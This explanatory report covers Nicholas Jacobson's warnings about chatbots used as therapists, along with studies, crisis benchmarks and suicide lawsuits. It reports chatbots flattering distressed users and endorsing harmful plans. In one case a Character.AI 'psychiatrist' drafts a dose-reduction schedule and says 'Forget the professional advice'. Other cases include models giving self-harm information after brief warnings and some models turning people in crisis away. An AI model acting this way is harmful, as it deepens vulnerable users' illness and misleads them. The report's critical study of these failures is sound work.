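# Nicholas Jacobson's warnings about general-purpose chatbots used as therapists

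## Who Jacobson is and what he warns against

Nicholas Jacobson is a clinical psychologist who builds and tests software for treating mental illness. He is an associate professor of biomedical data science and psychiatry at Dartmouth College's Geisel School of Medicine in New Hampshire, where he directs the AIM HIGH Lab, which works on AI and mental health. The lab has been developing Therabot, a chatbot that delivers psychotherapy, since 2019. In March 2025 the lab published the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapist, a chatbot that composes its replies instead of picking them from a script. Since then Jacobson has told journalists, podcast hosts and regulators that the chatbots most people turn to for help with their mental health can harm them.

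As a student, Jacobson expected to become a therapist and make his mark on the world that way, he said in Vitals' *Can Apps Help Solve the Mental Health Crisis?* Before Therabot, he worked on rule-based chatbots. A designer writes every line of these programs in advance, as with the menus of a telephone helpline, so they cannot say anything unplanned but also cannot adapt much to the user. In November 2025 he testified before an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and he has also appeared before New Hampshire lawmakers, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Because his colleague Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the trial's first author, gives interviews on the same subjects, it matters which of them made a given statement.

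### The shortage of therapists and the turn to chatbots

Jacobson starts from the shortage of therapists. In a May 2025 story by the news agency AFP, which The Star ran as *US researchers seek to legitimise AI mental health care* (2025), he said that even ten times as many would be too few. According to figures The Mental Health Evolution Podcast published with its July 2026 interview of him, even the best-supplied parts of the United States have only about 35 mental-health providers per 100,000 people, and roughly one person in three has a mental disorder in any given year. That is more than 900 people with a disorder for each provider, and a tenfold increase in providers would still leave over 90. Whether that is too many depends on how many of them would seek treatment, which the calculation leaves out.

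More than a third of Americans live in an area with a shortage of mental-health professionals, according to Axios' *Tech firms, states look to rein in AI chatbots' mental health advice* (2025). "One of the things that doesn't scale well is humans," Jacobson said in MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025). He puts unemployment among psychologists below 1% even in recessions.

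Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the laws restricting AI therapy in Illinois and Nevada, rejects the shortage of therapists as an argument for chatbots. He told Shastri (2025), in the Associated Press story *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, that offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts for that reason is "such a privileged position".

People use chatbots for mental-health support anyway. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a survey in which 49% of people with self-reported mental-health problems had used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for support. It also cites a study by Stanford researchers in which 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used large language models for mental-health purposes. Jacobson's estimate, "about half the mental health population", matches the first figure.

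In testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Wei (2025) noted that AI companies report less emotional use than the surveys do. An OpenAI study that Wei cites found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. These figures need not conflict, since OpenAI counted conversations and the surveys counted people. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day for work and confides in it twice a year counts as one person in a survey's total for emotional use, but adds only two conversations a year to OpenAI's.

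### Four kinds of product

Jacobson's argument depends on differences in how developers build these products. Most of them use a foundation model, a large language model trained on broad data, mostly from the internet.

A general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT offers such a model as an assistant for any task. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT as a treatment, but people use it as one. A man named Darren told AFP that it was helping him manage a traumatic stress disorder and that he would recommend it to others.

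The developer of a prompted therapy app leaves the model unchanged and adds a written instruction to act as a therapist. Stanford lists one example, CounselorGPT, a version of ChatGPT billed as an "AI Therapist and Psychologist". Some developers also use retrieval-augmented generation, which doesn't change the model either. They attach a library of documents, and the software finds passages that resemble the user's message and adds them to the instruction before the model replies.

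Companion apps let users talk to a character that acts as a friend, a partner or some other persona. Character.AI is the best known, and its users create many of the characters. Some of these characters pose as clinicians. Testers for Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) talked with five of the platform's most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters.

Therabot belongs to the remaining kind, the purpose-built therapy chatbot, whose developers train the model itself to deliver psychological treatment.

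The boundaries are less clear in practice. A person who types "act as a therapist" into ChatGPT has in effect made their own prompted therapy app, and Jacobson treats the two cases as much the same. Marketing labels do little to help tell products apart. Shastri describes how the chatbot app Earkick first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it so the app would turn up in searches, and in September 2025 changed "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care".

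Researchers and campaigners also classify chatbots differently. Branch (2025), in *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, reports a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which 72% of US teenagers said they had used AI companions. But Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told the US Senate that the group counts ChatGPT as a companion whenever someone uses it for emotional support. The 72% may therefore cover much more than the use of apps like Character.AI.

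### What he has said, and about which products

The first round of publicity, in March 2025, was about Therabot. In Dartmouth News' *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson compared the improvements in the trial with those of traditional outpatient therapy, and added that there is "no replacement for in-person care". MIT Technology Review covered the trial that month and gave its own, sharper warning that the result was no go-ahead for the dozens of companies promoting therapy bots in a regulatory grey area. The extract in Slashdot's *First Trial of Generative AI Therapy Shows It Might Help With Depression* quotes only one researcher, Heinz. In April, Jacobson discussed building Therabot on the podcast *What's Your Problem?*. According to the podcast's publisher, Pushkin, the work had taken his team more than 100,000 hours and a few false starts.

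Jacobson gave his fullest warning in May 2025 on Depresh Mode, John Moe's podcast about mental health. He warned about foundation models and the prompted therapy apps built on them, and he named no company. He said a developer takes a foundation model, tells it to "act as a therapist", adds an interface, "and that's it". Jacobson attributes the problem to the model's training data. The internet has good accounts of evidence-based treatment but also a great deal of fiction, including stories of therapists who have affairs with their clients, and a model told to play a therapist can draw on either.

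Jacobson said that the care these chatbots provide is sometimes okay, but that much of the time they do not offer techniques that are known to work. Sometimes they are actively harmful, at rates he called pretty high, though he gave no figure. As evidence he mentioned earlier work by his own team and suicides that chatbots acting as therapists had contributed to, but he did not elaborate on either. When a listener asked about flattery, he agreed that many of these products offer little besides validation.

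Jacobson made his clearest statement on companion apps in mid-2025. He told Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article for the crisis-care publication CrisisTalk, that companion models are unregulated and learned how a psychotherapist should act mainly from the internet, and that tragic outcomes have followed. The article discusses Character.AI at length, including a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user, but those passages are Hepburn's, and Jacobson speaks of companions in general. He does not name Character.AI on Depresh Mode either, and in the AFP story Earkick's chief executive brings it up while defending his own product. Citing Jacobson as a critic of Character.AI in particular would overstate what he says in these interviews.

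Jacobson discussed general-purpose chatbots with Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, a CrisisTalk podcast that appears to date from the same year. He said that prompting a model such as ChatGPT to act as a therapist is the most common way people use AI for their mental health, and probably the least effective at producing evidence-based responses. He cited no study comparing the methods.

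He also distinguished the trust a patient needs in a therapist from the dependency a companion can foster. Therabot is trained not to return a user's "I love you" but to ask what lies behind the feeling, much as a psychologist would.

In August 2025, just after Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, Jacobson told Axios that such a ban "really squashes development in the space". He also criticized the existing rules, which in his view give the leading chatbot companies no incentive to make their products safe for people with mental-health problems. He thought a new oversight body would be needed.

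The following month he told Shastri that the field should proceed with "much greater caution", and complained that Illinois gave developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. State officials have a different objection to AI therapy, which such evidence might not address. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that licenses therapists, told Shastri that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, and that AI cannot truly replicate any of them at present. Still, Jacobson has a point that the bans can block a purpose-built system without affecting ChatGPT. Illinois and Nevada prohibit products that claim to treat mental illness, but Shastri notes that many of the new state laws do not cover general-purpose chatbots, which make no such claim.

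ChatGPT was a main topic when Jacobson appeared on Being Well Podcast's *AI Therapy* in September 2025. Nearly ten minutes of the episode covered the risks of using it as a therapist and the difference between general and therapy-specific AI. The hosts say in the episode's description that chatbots may already be the largest providers of mental-health services in the country. In an ABC News segment the same year, Jacobson called the companies that supply the models "reactionary instead of proactive", according to Geisel School of Medicine's *How AI Is Replacing Mental Health Guidance*.

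### Speed, polish and responsible use

Most of these statements are about speed. Software companies have long admired the motto "move fast and break things", but bad advice to someone in a depressive crisis can do harm that no later update can undo. Jacobson told ABC News that learning to provide effective care with generative AI is "not something that you can do in a month or two". He has also been cautious with his own chatbot, Therabot. After nearly six years of work, he told Moe that he was not comfortable releasing it, and in July 2026 it was still in beta testing, according to Dartmouth.

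He also thinks that polish hides the danger. In Dartmouth's notice of July 2026, he said it is easy to release a prototype that "looks great at first glance" before anyone has established that it is safe or that it works. Therabot's earliest version, which was trained on internet forums, failed obviously when it answered a depressed user with expressions of despair. Modern foundation models seldom fail so openly. They write warm, fluent prose whether or not the advice is sound, so a distressed reader has little to judge it by. Fluency isn't evidence of harm, but a good impression from a few conversations, whether the user's or the developer's, is weak evidence of safety.

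None of this leads Jacobson to tell people to stay away. When Newsweek raised the question in March 2026 of whether AI can actually help, he answered "Yes, if used responsibly". (A similar remark in The Washington Post, about not necessarily telling people to stop if a chatbot seems to be working for them, is Heinz's, as a list of press coverage from the Geisel School of Medicine makes clear.)

That condition is hard to rely on if users must meet it themselves, because severe depression or psychosis can impair their judgment. But Jacobson told Hepburn that it isn't enough for companies offering this kind of support to say "use it at your own risk".

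Jacobson's warnings about other people's products hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. In July 2026 he was still saying that "a lot of folks" were rushing into the field, and he repeated his March 2025 line about in-person care almost word for word. But he did change how he spoke of Therabot. In May 2025 he told Moe that the trial was a decent size for initial work but not convincing enough to justify a release, and that he wanted a larger one first. Later that year he told The New York Times that the evidence for Therabot's effectiveness "is strong", as quoted in Geisel School of Medicine's *Are A.I. Therapy Chatbots Safe to Use?*. By July 2026 he was writing in the journal Science that the treatment "could lead to a regime change in the field", according to the Geisel School of Medicine.

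In May 2025, according to AFP, Jacobson's team was considering a nonprofit to bring Therabot to people who cannot afford conventional care. By April 2026 Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company, Therabot Labs, and Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) credits Jacobson with licensing the technology and securing funding for it. He now stands to gain if regulators and patients accept his distinction between careful and careless products. The distinction may still be right, but his stake in it is a reason to give extra weight to evidence from people with no stake in Therabot.

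## Validation and engagement in place of treatment

Jacobson's most specific complaint about general-purpose chatbots and prompted therapy apps is that they agree with people whom a therapist would question. He makes it in passing, in answers to interviewers, but his remarks fit together as an argument:

1. Chatbots learn in training to give the replies that users like.
2. People in distress often hold beliefs that help to keep them ill.
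3. Treatment has to test those beliefs.
4. A chatbot that only validates therefore withholds treatment, and it may make the person worse by strengthening the beliefs.

The two halves of the conclusion need different evidence. A chatbot's replies are enough to show that it withholds treatment, but showing that it makes people worse is much harder, because researchers have to find out what users believe and do afterwards.

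### How training on ratings produces sycophancy

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight OpenAI gives each one affects how the model learns to reply.

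An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. A user complains that her whole family is against her, and the chatbot can either take her side or ask what happened. Suppose a quality signal scores the question 0.8 and the agreement 0.5, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for a tenth of the total, the question scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If they count for half, the agreement scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot.

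Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of that approval and began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after the release was complete.

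This is OpenAI's own early assessment of a single update, and the company promised to treat such faults as grounds for blocking future releases. But users' ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research published in Nature that year, which found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, and more so when users disclosed that they were vulnerable. Developers of therapy apps have good reason to want a warm chatbot, so they could make it sycophantic even if they ignored ratings.

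Chatbots from more than one company show this tendency. In a test of 11 systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on thousands of interpersonal dilemmas, the models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did, according to the website TherapyTribe. This figure is relative, so if people sided with the user 40 times in 100, the models would do so about 60 times.

### What a therapist would do instead

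Someone who is already underweight might ask a chatbot for help losing more. A chatbot that simply does as asked will provide a meal plan, a calorie target and encouragement. This might be good advice for someone else, but this user's wish to lose weight may be a symptom of an eating disorder, and the more effectively the chatbot helps, the more harm it does. A therapist would ask what the person weighs, what they have been eating and what they fear would happen if they stopped dieting, and would involve a doctor if the weight were dangerously low.

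The chatbot in this example can do harm through ordinary helpfulness, without flattery, if the user leaves out the crucial fact and the chatbot never asks about it. A therapist in the same room would probably notice it. Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in Therabot, told Valley News (2026) that an app responds only to the language people put into it. Jacobson's team tried to address this danger in software. He told Hepburn that Therabot's risk classifiers screen for dangerous eating-disorder behavior as well as suicide and self-harm.

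When the listener on Depresh Mode asked about flattery, Jacobson described the style of many foundation models and the products built on them as "pure validation". They keep prompting users to talk about themselves.

He then conceded that a whole form of therapy works in roughly this way. Its central idea, unconditional positive regard, goes back about 75 years, and many therapists still use it as one component of treatment. He objects that better-supported techniques exist. The concession weakens the claim that treatment has to test beliefs, since some treatment evidently doesn't, or not directly. But positive regard means accepting the person, and a therapist can accept a client completely without agreeing that the client's sister is plotting against him. Jacobson also recognizes that acceptance is useful. He told Hepburn that participants in the Therabot trial "felt like they could let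 their guards down" because they knew nobody would judge them.

Therabot is also meant to work on what cognitive therapists call distortions, ways of seeing the world that contribute to a person's illness. Jacobson wants it to do this through Socratic questioning, in which the therapist asks questions that lead the patient to examine a thought, rather than by contradicting people. Say a man is sure that a friend despises him because she hasn't answered a message. Telling him he deserves better friends would validate his belief, and telling him he is wrong would probably make him defend himself. A Socratic therapist would ask how long she usually takes to answer and what else might be keeping her busy. The therapist may hold up the two dots, as Jacobson put it, but leaves the patient to connect them.

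Therapists with no connection to Dartmouth give much the same reason for working this way. One therapist who took part in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) said that people are more likely to believe conclusions they have reached themselves.

### What happened when researchers tested chatbots

Scholich's team wrote two scenarios, one about a family conflict over a relationship and one about depression and social anxiety that led to suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to each message as if to a real person. In May 2024, the researchers sent the same messages to seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, Replika and Pi, and counted what the therapists and chatbots did in their replies.

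| Average number of times | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the person to say more about something specific | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the person said or did | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots affirmed and reassured more than the therapists did, but they also wrote about 3.6 times as many words, so the difference may mean little. Their lack of questions is harder to explain, because they asked half as often despite writing more. These figures support Jacobson's view that the chatbots were not doing what therapists do, but "pure validation" is a poor description of systems that made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists. He also said that such products keep asking people to talk about themselves, but these chatbots did so too rarely.

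Premature advice and validation can occur together, though. In the family scenario, Pi described the girlfriend's reaction as anger and threats and told the user he deserved someone who respected him. A therapist who read the exchange objected that this was unfair to the girlfriend, since the chatbot knew so little about her.

These models are now old, but a newer study had similar results. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that chatbots showed remarkable empathy in live sessions but struggled to adapt cognitive behavioral therapy techniques to the individual.

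Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested whether chatbots would endorse bad ideas. Clark, a physician at Boston University, posed as three teenagers: a depressed girl, a boy in a manic episode and a 14-year-old boy with conduct problems. As each teenager, he asked ten chatbots to support two plans that any competent clinician would oppose. He counted only explicit support and reported it in 19 of 60 cases, or 32%, although his tables add up to 20.

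All ten chatbots opposed the manic boy's wish to try cocaine, and nine opposed bringing a knife to school. But four backed his plan to drop out of school to start a street mission, and three backed the 14-year-old's date with a 24-year-old teacher. Nine supported the depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends, and praised it in words like "mature" and "bold". (The remaining plan was a veiled reference to suicide.) The chatbots supported a plan most often when it sounded like self-care. Withdrawal of this kind is a common part of depression, so they were supporting a symptom of the girl's illness.

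Clark's results do not fit neatly with Jacobson's ranking of products. Jacobson has called prompting a model like ChatGPT probably the least effective way to get evidence-based responses, but ChatGPT and Gemini, when instructed to act as therapists, were among the safest chatbots in Clark's test. Each endorsed one bad plan, while the therapy app Earkick and the companion app Replika endorsed three each and the companion app Nomi endorsed five. This does not refute Jacobson, because refusing bad plans is a different skill from delivering treatment. The test was also small and rather artificial. Clark ran all the conversations himself, praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them for a clear answer, and he does not give the model versions.

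His conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The Consumer Federation of America and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund examined longer ones for their January 2026 report. One tester held a conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. All five ran on PipSqueak, the platform's default model. The tester played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant and with the psychiatrist who prescribed it.

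All five characters used sycophantic language, and two eventually supported the user's wish to stop the medication. One of the two changed its position over about 50 messages. When the user first raised the idea, at message 48, the character asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. About 15 messages later it praised the user's bravery. At message 68 it warned of withdrawal symptoms and recommended a doctor's guidance, but about 30 messages after that it gave a schedule for reducing the dose. When the user mentioned that the psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

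A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a long run of agreement makes further agreement more likely. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges. Still, five conversations by one tester with a fixed complaint cannot show how often this happens. The dosing schedule is much stronger evidence than phrases like "that resonates so much", which the campaigners also count as sycophancy but a good therapist might well say.

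The evidence so far concerns what chatbots write. There is less evidence on whether their agreement makes people worse. Vecchione and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident, with effects that lasted at least a week. Dohnány and colleagues, in Nature Mental Health, describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other. Their computer simulations show that the loop is possible, but not that it is common. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental-health harms of chatbots concluded that both the frequency of sycophancy and its impact on users remain unclear.

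### Keeping the user talking

Sycophancy and engagement-driven design are different things, though critics often treat them as one. A chatbot can flatter people even if its maker gains nothing from long conversations, and an app can pester its users without agreeing with them. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told Scientific American's *Why ChatGPT Shouldn’t Be Your Therapist* that developers code these tools to keep people on the platform for as long as possible, and do so by validating them unconditionally. That may be true of some products, but OpenAI's April 2025 update doesn't show it, because the signal OpenAI added rewarded approval, not time spent.

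Engagement-driven design is easier to see in the product around the model. The Consumer Federation of America found that Character.AI shows no dates or times on messages, which makes it easy to lose track of time in a long session. The platform also sent the tester e-mails with the line "Therapy bot sent you a message" and a link back to the conversation.

Users of general-purpose chatbots notice similar pressure. Over six months, Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 American adults who already used such chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. They interviewed all 18, and smaller groups kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups and gave exit interviews. One participant complained that a chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Another told a chatbot to stop asking questions, and it sent another message saying it wouldn't bother her anymore.

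Participants described validation as a separate problem. Several called their chatbot a "yes-man", and many had written standing instructions against flattery. These helped for a while, but participants had to keep correcting the chatbot, which is hardest for someone in distress. One said that its constant questions "made me spiral worse" until a session with a human therapist resolved the issue. Participants also valued the chatbots' immediate, cheap and nonjudgmental support, and some had given up therapy because of its cost.

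A study like this can show how reliance develops, but not how often it does. The sample was small and self-selected, and the researchers excluded people in acute distress, who may be most at risk. They also disclose that they began with the view that existing rules for AI are inadequate.

Heinz, rather than Jacobson, made the clearest statement from Dartmouth linking the two problems. He told Valley News in August 2026 that the underlying models can be sycophantic and "overly agreeable", and can be engaging just for the sake of engagement. He said his team never optimizes Therabot for that kind of engagement.

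### A therapeutic bond and a companion's affection

Jacobson told Hepburn that he sees attachment to Therabot as "fundamentally the only way" people could benefit from it, because the working alliance is the most studied explanation of how psychotherapy helps. He thinks clear roles keep this bond from becoming the kind of dependency people develop on companion chatbots.

Therapists have long had to manage transference, in which patients fall in love with them or come to see them as a parent. They usually respond by keeping the attention on the patient, as Therabot is trained to do when a user says "I love you." A companion chatbot that answers "I love you too" shifts the purpose of the relationship away from treatment.

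Jacobson's other distinction is that good therapy exhausts people because it makes them face things they would rather avoid. He thinks this is partly why his team saw no sign of problematic use in the trial. This is plausible, since few people overuse something that tires them, but he offered no measurements to support it.

Therabot's results make the distinction harder to draw. Users rated their bond with it nearly as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists, and they spent more than six hours with it on average, which Jacobson called "completely unheard of" for a digital treatment. On Depresh Mode he described users who nicknamed it Thera, checked in to see how it was doing and developed what seemed to be feelings of intimacy. Heinz told Valley News that some were disappointed when the trial ended. Critics would cite the same facts about a companion app as signs of dependency.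 The editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* notes that chatbots not built for therapy have produced similar bonds.

So attachment and hours of use are not enough to identify a harmful product. The six hours look modest over the eight-week trial, at about 45 minutes a week, or roughly one therapy session. Some diary-keepers in the study by Vecchione and colleagues spent up to four hours on a single session. But the six-hour average could include a few very heavy users, and Therabot, like its rivals, is available all night. Candido, who limits his own availability to emergencies, thinks constant access alone can create dependency.

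A better test would measure whether users see more of other people and need the chatbot less as they recover. Heinz's team ends each study with a formal hand-off, so participants have to stop using the chatbot. Subscription apps have a financial reason to avoid such an ending, and so will Therabot Labs if it sells Therabot by the month.

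## Crisis handling, deaths and lawsuits

On Depresh Mode in May 2025, Jacobson said he expected that chatbots were harming people now, and that some that had "acted as a therapist" had contributed to "actual real suicides". He named no person or product. In the same answer, he mentioned "pretty high rates" of harm, referring to these chatbots' care in general and not specifically to crises.

The first lawsuit over a suicide linked to ChatGPT came three months after Jacobson's warning, so he could not have been referring to that case, though it may support what he said.

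### How Therabot handles a crisis

Jacobson is more specific about what a chatbot should do when a user is in danger. He described Therabot's procedure to Hepburn, and it comes to four steps:

1. Separate models classify the risk in the user's messages. They distinguish a clear intention to die soon from thoughts of death with no intent to act, which are common among psychiatric patients. They also look for signs of violence toward others and dangerous substance use.
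2. Therabot keeps talking. Its training data include material written for crises, so that it can deliver crisis intervention itself.
3. A red button starts flashing in the app, and the app directs the user to emergency services, the 988 crisis line or a text line.
4. The software pages the research team, whose members review the messages and contact the participant.

In the first trial, staff monitored every message to and from Therabot in near real time rather than relying on the classifiers. Jacobson told Moe that he lost sleep during the first half because he was reading nearly all of the messages himself. As evidence of safety builds up, he plans to reduce this monitoring until people review only the messages that the classifiers flag. He told Hepburn that the classifiers had worked exceptionally well but gave no error rates. The rate of missed cases will matter most, because once staff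 stop reading everything, they will not see the messages that the classifiers miss.

### Whether the chatbot should keep talking

Jacobson thinks a chatbot should keep talking because someone who confides in it may be unwilling to call a crisis line or see a clinician. If the chatbot ends the conversation, that person loses the only help they were willing to use.

This argument depends on the quality of the replies. A sycophantic chatbot that keeps talking may deepen a user's despair, and a longer conversation gives its safeguards more chances to fail. Stopping may then be safer, even if the user feels rejected. Hepburn found in her own tests that general-purpose chatbots sometimes did stop. The triggers differed between chatbots and changed over the months, and some chatbots reacted only to very direct wording.

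Another option is to hand the person over to a human. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, writes in *Chatbot Safety* (MindSite News, February 2026) that showing a crisis-line number has become the standard "safe response", although there is little evidence that it works. In the one study of uptake he mentions, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody checked how many called. He wants "warm handoffs", in which the service connects the person to a crisis worker or to someone who books an appointment, and alerts a human when the danger is high.

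A chatbot can keep talking while it hands over, as Therabot does, but Therabot's fourth step is hard to copy on a large scale. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal intent. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week, or about 170,000 a day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 3,600 people working eight-hour shifts every day for the reviews alone. A large company could hire that many, but it would find it harder to reach users in dozens of countries when it may not know their names or locations. Many users would also object to strangers reading their conversations.

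### How foundation models respond to people in crisis

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) measured how five foundation models answer such messages. Each model answered about 2,000 messages from public mental-health datasets three times. GPT-4o mini, one of the five, then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) against criteria that psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience had helped write. About 60% of the messages showed no crisis, so the overall rates make the models look safer than they were for people in danger.

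| Model | Harmful replies to all messages | Harmful replies to messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 0.26% | 1.2% or less |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 2.79% | 17.51% |

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 0.35% of GPT-5 nano's replies were harmful, compared with 6.40% of Grok's. Grok also responded harmfully to more than one in six messages about self-harm. Jacobson's phrase "pretty high rates" fits Grok, but it fits GPT-5 nano much less well. The developer's safety work evidently makes a large difference, even when a model lacks the kind of clinical training Therabot received.

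OpenAI's models also improved between GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025. The rate of harmful replies about self-harm fell by more than half. GPT-4o mini often told people in crisis "I can't provide the help you need" and suggested a professional. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages earned only a middling score, many of them because they turned the user away like this. GPT-5 nano more often offered helplines for the user's region and simple techniques for calming down. This is closer to what Jacobson wants, since the model keeps engaging with the user while pointing to human help.

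All five models had trouble when users asked for information that could help them harm themselves but did not say they were in danger. They often gave factual answers, although models could recognize the same messages as signs of a crisis when researchers asked for a classification. That is a good argument for separate classifiers like Therabot's. Grok and Llama often began harmful replies with a brief warning, then gave the dangerous information. Insel describes a similar weakness in newer versions of ChatGPT, up to 5.2. In a test by Slingshot, which makes a competing therapy chatbot, they did well on direct questions about suicide and much worse on subtle ones.

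The automated scores are approximate. GPT-4o mini's scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the two humans were that close to each other 95% of the time. The researchers also sent each message without any earlier conversation, so the study did not test long exchanges, where OpenAI admits its safeguards are less reliable. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages do not describe the chatbots people were using at the end of 2026.

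### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The complaint centers on a companion character he had become attached to, but Garcia also alleges in it that he talked with characters that claimed to be therapists. Of the cases described here, this one most closely matches Jacobson's remark about suicides.

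The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne C. Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The parties settled in January 2026, before any court had decided whether Character.AI contributed to the boy's death.

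In October 2025, while the case was pending, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them in late November. The ban works only if the company can tell who is a minor, and it doesn't protect adults. The Consumer Federation of America's tester, who played an adult, still found "therapist" characters that would support stopping a prescribed drug.

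### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in the first lawsuit of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people close to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

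In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had misused the product and ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and do harm in the next. Grok and Llama did both within a single reply.

No court has decided the Raines' case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that on January 30, 2026, a judge in San Francisco ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated. By December 1 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). They were still in court that day, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco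 Courtroom*.

A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt the company from the strict rules of product liability. The families argue that it is a defective product because OpenAI designed it to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The court's answer to this question will not establish what caused any of the deaths.

The first coordinated lawsuits arose from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers are on the families' side. OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT, introducing parental controls in September 2025 and announcing an update the following month meant to recognize distress more reliably and guide people toward help.

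One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after those changes. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. Therabot would also have continued the conversation, but its software would have paged someone.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. Their examples include conversations in which ChatGPT assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. Because these cases depend largely on what OpenAI told the public, the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

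### Pennsylvania's suit over a "psychiatrist"

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner on May 1, 2026, for practicing medicine without a license. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April.

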